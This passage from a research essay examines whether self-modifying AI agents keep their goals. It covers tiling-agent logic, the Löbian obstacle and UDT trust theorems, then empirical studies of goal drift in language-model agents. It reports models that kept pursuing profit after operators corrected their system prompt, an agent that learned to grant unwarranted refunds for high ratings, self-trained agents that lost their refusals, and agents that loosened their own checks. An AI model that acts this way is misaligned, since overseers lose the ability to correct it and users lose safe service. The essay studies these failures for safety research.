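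This protection is valuable but hard to achieve. The limit holds only if the check covers every situation the agent might meet, and in practice designers can test only a sample. Someone also has to keep the original planner and update its beliefs. Otherwise it will reject good changes because its forecasts are outdated. And if the original planner makes poor choices, a successor can pass the check by choosing just as poorly.

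Comparison with the original is less effective against a proposal module selected for getting plans accepted. A fixed evaluator has a fixed set of mistakes, and each upgrade makes the module better at finding them. The designers would have to limit how many proposals the module can try and compare the accepted plans with the diamonds they actually produce.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the check. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a revised improvement mechanism may relax the criteria for accepting later changes, so guarantees about the old mechanism must be checked again for the new one. For the diamond agent, a rewrite that lets the proposal module try 5,000 plans instead of 20 needs at least as much scrutiny as a rewrite of the goal, even if it doesn't change which plans the agent prefers today.

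## Can an agent judge whether it understands its own changes?

An agent can check every rewrite and still go wrong if it is too easily satisfied that it understands them. Its standard of understanding determines which changes to its goal, representation and planner it accepts. That standard is also part of the agent, so a rewrite can lower it.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the rewrites the diamond agent considers would damage its goal, and that its test catches 90% of those. Each rewrite then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of doing damage. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the test caught 99% of the damaging rewrites, each rewrite would have a 0.0001 chance of doing damage, and the goal would have about a 90% chance of surviving all 1,000. An agent that has the 90% test but believes it has the 99% test will think its goal is fairly safe, when it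 will probably lose that goal.

Now suppose one rewrite makes the test faster by skipping some checks, so it catches only half the faults. The agent tries the faster test on a few dozen old rewrites, gets the same results as before and installs it. The chance of surviving the next 1,000 rewrites is now below 1%. Later changes to the test have to pass only this looser version, so the test can keep getting looser.

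The agent can't easily tell from its own record how reliable its test for harmful rewrites is. With a test that catches 90% of them, it still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites undamaged. A test that catches 99% makes that outcome only about two and a half times as likely. Testers would learn more by planting faults. Out of 100 rewrites that they knew to be harmful, the weaker test would miss about ten and the stronger one about one. But testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

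### Proof as the standard

The strictest standard is proof, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires for every rewrite. If the axioms are true, a proof leaves no 0.001 chance of error to accumulate over many rewrites. But in a 2013 draft on tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

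Suppose the diamond agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe for its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a useful successor will think of things that the agent hasn't. All it can prove is that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it also needs to know, for every action *b*:

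If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

The agent already relies on T, but a consistent theory can't assert in general that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when T can prove A itself, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out. If T could prove this implication for every statement A, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's resulting inability to trust its successors the "Löbian obstacle".

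The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" but doesn't prove A. Adding "A is false" to T as an axiom gives a consistent theory, because T doesn't prove A. The enlarged theory also proves that T doesn't prove A, because if T did, A would be true. But this is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

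Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the practical difficulty with a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved a certain action safe, the machine can infer only that a proof exists, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly. It has to get the proof and check it line by line before acting. The same limit applies to the machine's own reasoning. If the machine has a short proof that a very long proof exists, it can't act until it has worked through the long one.

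Designers could patch this by letting the machine act whenever it has proved that a proof exists. Weaver shows that some cases would remain. Suppose a furnace has infinitely many settings, and the machine has proved that for each setting there is a proof that the setting is safe. It still can't conclude that all the settings are safe. No consistent theory of the usual kind can always take that last step, because T can prove that, for every number *g*, T proves that *g* doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1. (If *g* doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms it. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything.) If T could conclude from this that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency.

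### Why weaker successors run out

An agent could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a basic theory, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈.

After 100 rewrites the agent reasons in T₀, the weakest theory in the list, and can't approve even an exact copy of itself. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. Logicians can use infinite ordinals to extend the list beyond the whole numbers, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps. The agent's reasoning also becomes weaker with each rewrite, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

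### Logics that avoid the obstacle

The trouble isn't peculiar to arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb's theorem follows from three ordinary assumptions about belief, once the agent can form statements that refer to themselves:

- If the agent believes A, and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

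Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic with these features. The paper proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

Weaver's own solution adds the term "assertible" to the theory, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The theory can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general axiom for inferring A from "A is assertible". It can then prove, without contradiction, that all its own theorems are assertible. This solves the earlier case if designers let the machine act on "it is assertible that the furnace is safe". For each setting, the machine has shown that a proof of safety exists, so it is assertible that the setting is safe. One of Weaver's axioms then makes it assertible that all the settings are safe.

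Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. The machine can't establish that the original theory is sound, so its designers must choose a sound one.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) instead changes what the agent has to prove. In its setting, a program can be asked whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some other program as its successor. A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of its successors. A cautious program accepts a successor only if it can prove in T that the successor is good.

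To accept itself, the cautious program would have to prove that whenever T proves a program is good, that program is good. A program that refuses chocolate, for example, is clearly not good, so the cautious program would have to prove that T never proves it is good. It would therefore have to prove that T is consistent.

Under Payor's new definition, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is also good in this sense. To accept itself, the program now only has to prove one thing about its successors, which is "if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good". This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts every successor that the first program would have accepted.

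Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone proposed it 13 years earlier. The new program still rejects some successors it should accept, such as one that requires only a proof that a proof exists.

The method also doesn't check whether T is correct. "If P, then P" is true in every theory, so the program would accept itself even if T were wrong. Suppose a certain program refuses chocolate and accepts no successors, but T contains a false axiom that it accepts chocolate. The agent would prove this program good, adopt it as a successor and still approve of its own method. Payor says that his new definition guarantees chocolate along the whole chain only if T's proofs are trustworthy.

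### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that is nearly sure of its theory may escape the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would tile. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that revises its estimates when someone shows it a new argument. Suppose someone shows it an argument that a second argument exists, and that the second argument supports a high yield from the diamond factory. If the estimator trusts itself, it should raise its estimate without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but studying the idea properly requires a clearer picture of how such an estimator would work.

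Using probabilities brings back the small chance of error at each rewrite. A commenter on Payor's post suggested letting the agent accept this chance as long as it shrinks fast enough with each rewrite. If the *n*th rewrite damages the goal with probability 0.001/*n*², the goal has about a 99.8% chance of surviving any number of rewrites. But the standard becomes very strict, because the thousandth rewrite can have only a one in a billion chance of doing damage.

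An overconfident agent could report that figure for a rewrite that was far riskier. Payor made a similar point in his reply, asking why anyone would trust the probabilities. The best approach he knows is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it hasn't had time to prove or refute. It works like a market in which programs bet on statements, and the market's prices are its probabilities. Under an older test of rationality, an agent fails if a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as it does can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. When computing is limited, "knows exactly as much" is unclear, because the bookmaker may have done more arithmetic. Logical induction replaces this test with a weaker requirement, that no efficient program can make unlimited profits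 from the inductor while risking only a limited amount.

Logical inductors come to trust their own later probabilities. Suppose an inductor learns only that next year, after more thought, it will assign a 90% probability to a rewrite being safe. As Payor understands the result, it should then assign a probability close to 90% today. The inductor relies on a conclusion without having seen the reasoning, which is roughly what the proof-based agent couldn't do.

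The guarantee holds only in the long run, though. The inductor's probabilities may still be badly wrong for a finite time, and an agent may have to make an important rewrite during that time. The guarantee also assumes that the later self runs the same algorithm, so it doesn't apply if a rewrite replaces the algorithm with one that skips half its checks.

### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

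Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose not to modify itself. They say that one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if, given the chance, the earlier stage wouldn't prefer to modify the later one. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

Their agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning anything about its situation. In a standard example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that sees heads and thinks only about the future keeps its money. If it had known about the game before the toss, it would have wanted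 to rewrite itself to pay, because a policy of paying was then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An updateless agent pays for the same reason, without needing to rewrite itself.

The version of UDT that matters most here, UDT 1.0, makes one choice at a time. When the agent observes *o*, it takes the action *a* that maximises

E(u | π(o) = a)

Here *u* is the agent's utility, π is its policy, and the expectation uses the agent's initial probabilities. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world responds only to its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because a single computation makes every decision, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent, however, must rely on a later self whose choices it can't yet predict.

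Under UDT 1.0, the agent still has later choices to trust, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red, and it would gain from a rewrite that made it press green both times. Demski and colleagues first excluded such cases by assuming that any policy at least as good overall as the agent's own also looks at least as good one choice at a time. They rejected the resulting theorem as an explanation of trust because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

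Their main theorem concerns any self-modifying action *m* that the agent could take on observing *o*:

E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ max E(u | π(o) = a)

The maximum is over the actions *a* that don't modify the agent. In other words, the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to the best thing it could do without one. Imagine that the diamond agent could solder its circuits today so that it is certain to dig at the mine tomorrow. The theorem needs five assumptions:

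- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't force a further rewrite. The soldering settles what the agent does tomorrow and nothing else.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* The world neither rewards nor punishes rewriting as such. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, if the agent is going to dig tomorrow anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent can define the best pair of choices for today and tomorrow. If it knows only that tomorrow's choice will be the one from that pair, it still expects at least as much as the pair is worth.
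- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the best choice for tomorrow, considered alone, is also the one from the best pair. This excludes cases like the two buttons.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, though it needn't know which action that will produce.

In the proof, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder today and digging tomorrow, which can't be worth more than the best pair of choices. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects at least that much if it does the right thing today and leaves tomorrow's choice to whatever process picks the best pair. By the last two assumptions, its own decision rule is such a process, and it will follow that rule anyway. So it gains nothing by soldering.

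### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument depends mostly on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the best pair of choices is worth 100 diamonds, but the agent knows that it makes mistakes and expects only 80 if it leaves tomorrow's choice open. If it already knows an option for tomorrow that would bring 90, it has a good reason to lock that option in today. The assumption rules out the kind of self-doubt that makes an agent careful about its own judgement.

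An overconfident agent can satisfy the assumption. The agent must expect at least the value of the best pair, so an agent that expects 120 qualifies even if it would get only 40. The theorem's expectations all come from the agent's own beliefs, which don't have to be accurate. A diamond agent that mistook silicon carbide for diamond could meet all five assumptions. The theorem would then imply that the agent had no strict preference for any rewrite, including one that would make it choose real diamond.

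The theorem also allows an agent with no strict preference for a rewrite to be indifferent to it, as the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues was.

Limited Self-Modification excludes the rewrites that matter most for this question, which are changes to the agent's standard of understanding. Such a change affects every later decision, while the theorem covers only changes to a single response. Demski and colleagues expect better theorems to relax this limit. But they suspect that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn in finite time how a permanent change to itself turns out.

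Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes a different restriction. The first paper treats self-modifications as a special class of action whose effects are known with certainty. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. A diamond agent that dug near its own power cable would have to consider that risk, even though digging isn't meant to change the agent. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

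Limited computing power causes a further difficulty, because an updateless agent acts on the probabilities it started with, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, since it has had no time to compute. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use its later calculations whenever that is to its advantage, as UDT already does with some ordinary evidence. For example, suppose the predictor uses a coin of unknown bias and shows the agent some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 takes them into account, and the agent pays only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. Nobody has yet worked out how to treat calculations this way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent has only been calculating.

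*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed note from 2026, tries to do without perfect knowledge. It describes the 2025 theorem as assuming that the agent has a coherent prior (starting probabilities that don't contradict one another) and logical omniscience (knowledge of everything that follows from what it knows). The note lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by a small amount ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. The note then argues that the agent's average error over time falls to zero if the agent learns well enough.

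Even if the argument is correct, a falling average error is weak protection against changes that the agent can't undo. Imagine an agent that badly misjudges a rewrite on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on. By the millionth decision it has made only seven such mistakes, and its average error is tiny. But one of the seven could have removed its ability to recognise diamonds. According to the note, the agent must also keep exploring to reach the best overall results. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it may see this exploration as a waste and modify itself to stop.

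### Where sound judgement comes from

These results show that an agent needn't abandon sound judgement merely because it can't prove that it is sound, as the Löbian obstacle had seemed to require. But none of them makes an agent's judgement sound. Weaver and Payor rely on a sound theory that someone else has chosen, and the UDT theorem relies on the agent's faith in its own choices.

Logical induction goes further by including a way for judgement to improve. If an inductor's probabilities are wrong in a systematic way that an efficient program can detect and bet on, the betting eventually corrects them. This ties the agent's beliefs to mathematical facts it can sooner or later check, but not to its goal in the same way. The agent will find out whether a large number is prime, but it may never learn whether carbon-14 should have counted as diamond, or whether a rewrite ten years ago made it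 slightly worse at identifying diamond.

It may be safer to keep the standard where the agent can't change it. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that any modification depends on something outside the operation, and that the usual structure of self-reference collapses when self-modification extends to that too. Likewise, planted faults can measure the agent's test only if the agent can't rewrite the list of faults or the count of those missed.

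A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) suggested studying systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level, while everything below it can become very powerful. Guarantees might be easier to get, because the top level would never have to approve its own replacement. Demski was doubtful. He thought studying what the system converges to wouldn't help, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. And if designers don't know what algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. The top level might then stay fixed while something beneath it took over the judging.

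### Whether the theorems apply to neural networks

Herd worries that continued learning will shift a network's goals, but he doubts that tiling theory is relevant to AI built from neural networks. He sees it as a theory of formal proof about successor agents, and a network has no list of axioms to reason from.

The objection to formal proof is partly out of date. In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results could be strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. He would rather establish that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than prove that each action is safe.

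He also uses tiling as a test that a design can fail. If an agent would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it, even if they never mean to give it that chance. People can ask this about a network without reading axioms out of it. The idea of trust also covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he has moved away from perfecting decision theory towards a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.

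This answers Herd's point about proof better than his point about learning. The 2025 theorem treats a self-modification as an action that the agent can decline, but a network that keeps learning changes with every update and has no chance to decline. *Communication & Trust* comes closer to addressing learning, since an afternoon spent sorting abrasives could count as an action that may disrupt the agent's computation. But the agent would have to estimate the likelihood of disruption, and a network whose idea of diamond was drifting towards hardness might not detect any risk.

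Demski expects that a complete theory of tiling under limited computing power could leave the question of when people can trust AI largely unanswered, because it would mainly cover agents whose values are already specified. A trained network is not such an agent, though the diamond agent is in theory. He thinks tiling results are a long way from leading to concrete advice that isn't obvious, and in late 2024 he knew of nobody else still working on them.

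## Which parts drift in language-model agents that alter themselves

Engineers already build agents that rewrite parts of themselves, without a theory of when an agent can trust its own changes. They test each rewrite by experiment, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. These agents run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can write code and call other programs.

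Most language-model agents that alter themselves leave the network unchanged. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built an agent that can rewrite even the procedure by which it improves itself. One program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. In 100 rounds, its score at predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 0.71. The first version scored 0 only because it answered in the wrong format, so part of that gain is trivial. The language model stayed frozen, and the researchers kept the tasks and the grading fixed. They say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

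Other agents retrain their own weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares how an agent's safety changes when the agent alters its weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of its steps and how it combines their results).

### Weights

In a system called Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested several such models on standard sets of harmful requests before and after this training, and every model became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every tenth step, safety declined gradually. The practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

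Something similar happened with SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising the steps it recently got wrong. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this practice, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards.

A retrained agent that clicks on a phishing site may have stopped caring about the danger or stopped recognising it, and the safety score is the same in both cases. Shao and colleagues describe the change as forgetting, which suggests a loss of skill. Researchers could check by asking the agent to label phishing sites as a separate task. If it labelled them correctly but clicked on them anyway, it would still have the skill.

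Herd worried about this kind of change. Omohundro's argument doesn't cover it because the agent had no rewrite that it could refuse. The result also fits the broader view that every part must stay tied to the goal, since the training rewarded only coding.

### Memory

An agent can also change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises strategies from its past attempts and rereads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues let it do this for three rounds of ordinary programming. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and 20.6% of harmful requests succeeded, up from 0.6%.

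The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, and refusals rose to 66.9%. A one-sentence instruction can't teach a model to recognise harmful code, so at least the part of the decline that it reversed was not a loss of skill. Without its memories, the network would presumably still refuse almost everything.

In another test, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when it suddenly began behaving unsafely. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with high ratings. Its instructions to serve customers stayed the same, but it now treated high ratings as a substitute for good service. This is closer to a change in how the agent interpreted its goal than a change in the goal itself.

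This poses a difficulty for gradualists, because a single memory caused the change. A limit on how fast goals may change would have had to detect how much that memory mattered when the agent stored it. The result is more favorable to outside correction, because operators who tested the agent every ten rounds, as the researchers did, could have caught the change soon after it happened and deleted the memory.

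Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. One medical agent, whose past patients had liked being reassured, advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Since the researchers chose the histories, the result shows how strongly memory can influence an agent's behavior, but not how often an agent would acquire such memories on its own.

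### Drift within the context window

The context window is also a kind of memory, because what an agent reads or writes there influences what it does next, even if nobody thinks of this as self-modification. To measure the effect, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails from simulated colleagues that pressed them to pursue profit instead, but none ordered them to change their goal.

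The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This comparison partly controls for skill, because an agent that often misjudges a company's emissions should do so in both runs.

In the hardest setting, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs that required it to switch goals, even after 64 steps of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. All the models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

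Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the agent's history. When they replaced the history with an equally long message that repeated the same word fragment, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased as the strings accumulated. They conclude that agents tend to copy the patterns in their context, though they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

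The random strings also show a weakness in the score. An agent that copied them would be unable to trade and would get the maximum drift score, even though it had lost only the ability to act on its goal and had not acquired a different goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the others kept to their goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, however, several continued in the direction it had taken. This weakens the support that their earlier stability seems to give to the view that capable agents protect their goals. A more capable successor that reads its predecessor's notes could inherit drift in the same way.

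In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, followed by ten steps in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Most of the models that then took over identified profit as the current goal and invested new money to pursue it, but they didn't sell the old low-emission stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the total budget, and the same models had recovered completely in other settings.

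Part of the drift came from how the models read their instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt left it unclear whether the budget included stocks the fund already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt made this clear. This misunderstanding would count as a change of goal under a score that records only purchases and sales.

Another of their experiments tested how models respond to outside correction. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on seeking profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. The record of past behaviour influenced the models that didn't switch more than the corrected goal did. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models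 had missed the edit or chosen to ignore it. They also warn that an agent that resists drift very well may resist correction too.

### What agents report about their goals

At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues also asked the model what goal it was pursuing. Another language model judged whether the answer matched the original goal, the competing one or a mixture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a misaligned goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Across the four models, these answers closely followed the measured drift.

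This is useful to operators, because asking an agent about its goal takes less work than auditing its trades. It is weaker evidence that a model has access to its own internal states, because the model could infer a goal from the earlier trades in its context window, as any outside reader could. A better test would train a preference into the weights, remove all trace of the training from the context and then ask the model about that preference.

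A model that accurately reports its goal won't necessarily act on it either. The models that took over from GPT-4o mini often reported the correct goal but only partly corrected the portfolio.

### Indexes of drift

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, argues that behaviour can drift in any long-running system of several language-model agents, even without weight updates. He gives three reasons: old material crowds the context window, the agents meet inputs that look less and less like their training data, and each output becomes a later input. For example, one needlessly long reply sets a precedent for more.

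He simulated 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with between 5 and 1,847 interactions each, although he describes them in his list of limitations as if they came from real financial firms. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on the assumptions behind the simulation, so they can't show how real agents behave. SE-Agent and the trading experiments provide better evidence for drift with fixed weights.

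Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including reply consistency, tool choice, output length and how often people have to step in. An agent that switched to a better tool would lose points, just as it would if it had changed its goals.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) applied a drift index to the language model Qwen3-8B as it tried to improve its own answers. In each cycle, the model answered a task, and the system assessed the answer and used the assessment to write a prompt asking for a better one. The procedure, as described, changed the prompt, not the weights. They ran up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, mathematics and truthfully answering questions that invite common misconceptions.

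Their Goal Drift Index compares the model's current replies with its original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic signal measures how far the meaning of a reply has moved, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The distributional signal does the same for recent replies as a group. The structural signal tracks features such as length and lists, and the lexical signal tracks how often each word appears. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from examples people had labelled as drifted or not. The system stops if the index passes 0.44. It also checks explicit constraints, such as writing valid code or not inventing facts.

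| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Gradualists can take some encouragement from this. The index compares each version with the original, so small steps can't add up to a large change unnoticed, as they could under Goertzel's first metagoal. The index rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles on average. But Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same cycles without their safeguards, so we can't tell whether the safeguards kept drift low. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled down as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the second figure matches its count of 173 out of 189.

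The index is also a poor guide to goals. If the diamond agent keeps its plan but rewrites it in a completely different format with none of the same words, the structural and lexical signals alone could add 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.33, about the average in these experiments. If the agent instead plans to make quartz but keeps its format and most of its words, the semantic signal can add at most 0.38, and the distributional signal would have to supply the rest to reach the threshold. The index can also rise because the model has become more skilful, since correcting a wrong answer moves a reply away from the original.

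### Tools

An agent that writes or adopts a tool gives itself a new part, and which tools it accepts depends on how well it requires itself to understand them. Shao and colleagues gave agents based on eight models a harmless job for which they might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar but risky job, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Over 25 such pairs, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In slightly more than half of these failures the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

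Researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%. The model apparently had much of the skill it needed but didn't use it until told to. Since every sample was malicious, the test doesn't show how many harmless projects the model would have rejected under the same instruction.

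The agents' goals and weights stayed the same in both experiments. The agents accepted parts they hadn't examined well enough, as we would expect if every part must stay tied to the goal. But neither experiment followed an agent over many changes, so the experiments show how a harmful part gets in but not whether an agent's standards fall over time.

### Workflow and code

A program called AFlow searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on programming problems. AFlow started with an agent that answered once and ended with one that made three attempts and selected the best. The final agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3% for the original agent.

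Choosing among three attempts could by itself account for nearly all of this. Assume that each attempt still has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, that the attempts are independent, and that the selection step always picks code over a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, which happens 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. The model needn't have become more likely to write harmful code on any one attempt. The selection step's subgoal was to find the fullest answer, which makes this a small example of the subsystem alignment problem. Telling that step to consider safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

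In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that changes its own code. It started with a simple coding agent built around a frozen language model. In each of 80 iterations, an agent analysed logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of itself. The system tested the copy on programming problems and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. For later iterations, the system could start from any agent in the archive, but it favoured high scorers with few successors.

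The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark. The improvements also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the agent hadn't just adapted to one model. Two of the agents in the best agent's line of descent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

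These scores measure skill at programming. An agent that stopped caring about anything the benchmark leaves out would look like an improvement, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify such a fault. They saw no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in a sandbox under human supervision. But one feature their system discovered was making several attempts and having a model pick the best, and the same arrangement caused AFlow's agent to lose most of its refusals.

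The machine's successors mostly differ from it in how they gather or use evidence about a rewrite. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole family lines. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that study their results on several tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, before they edit themselves. The hyperagents went furthest. In a preliminary trial, the system could also change how it chose which agents to modify, though that rule stayed fixed in the main experiments.

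### Why outside graders hide the hardest case

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also protects the agent from one kind of failure. If a rewrite makes a coding agent too easily satisfied with its own work, its benchmark score drops and the Darwin Gödel Machine becomes less likely to build on that version, even though the agent can no longer detect the fault itself. An agent that graded itself would give the rewrite a higher score and build on it.

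Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply control theory to language-model agents in a position paper, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. They argue that feedback from the environment can't correct a failure that starts in the part of the agent that interprets the feedback. They recommend a fast process that holds the agent to its current goal and a slow one that revises the goal after repeated failures. The slow process would need a sound standard, or it could revise a goal that was working.

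The runs are also too short to reveal rare damage. If each rewrite carries the same 0.1% risk as in the earlier example, a run of 80 rewrites has about a 92% chance of showing no damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents also form a branching tree, so none of them is the product of 80 successive changes.

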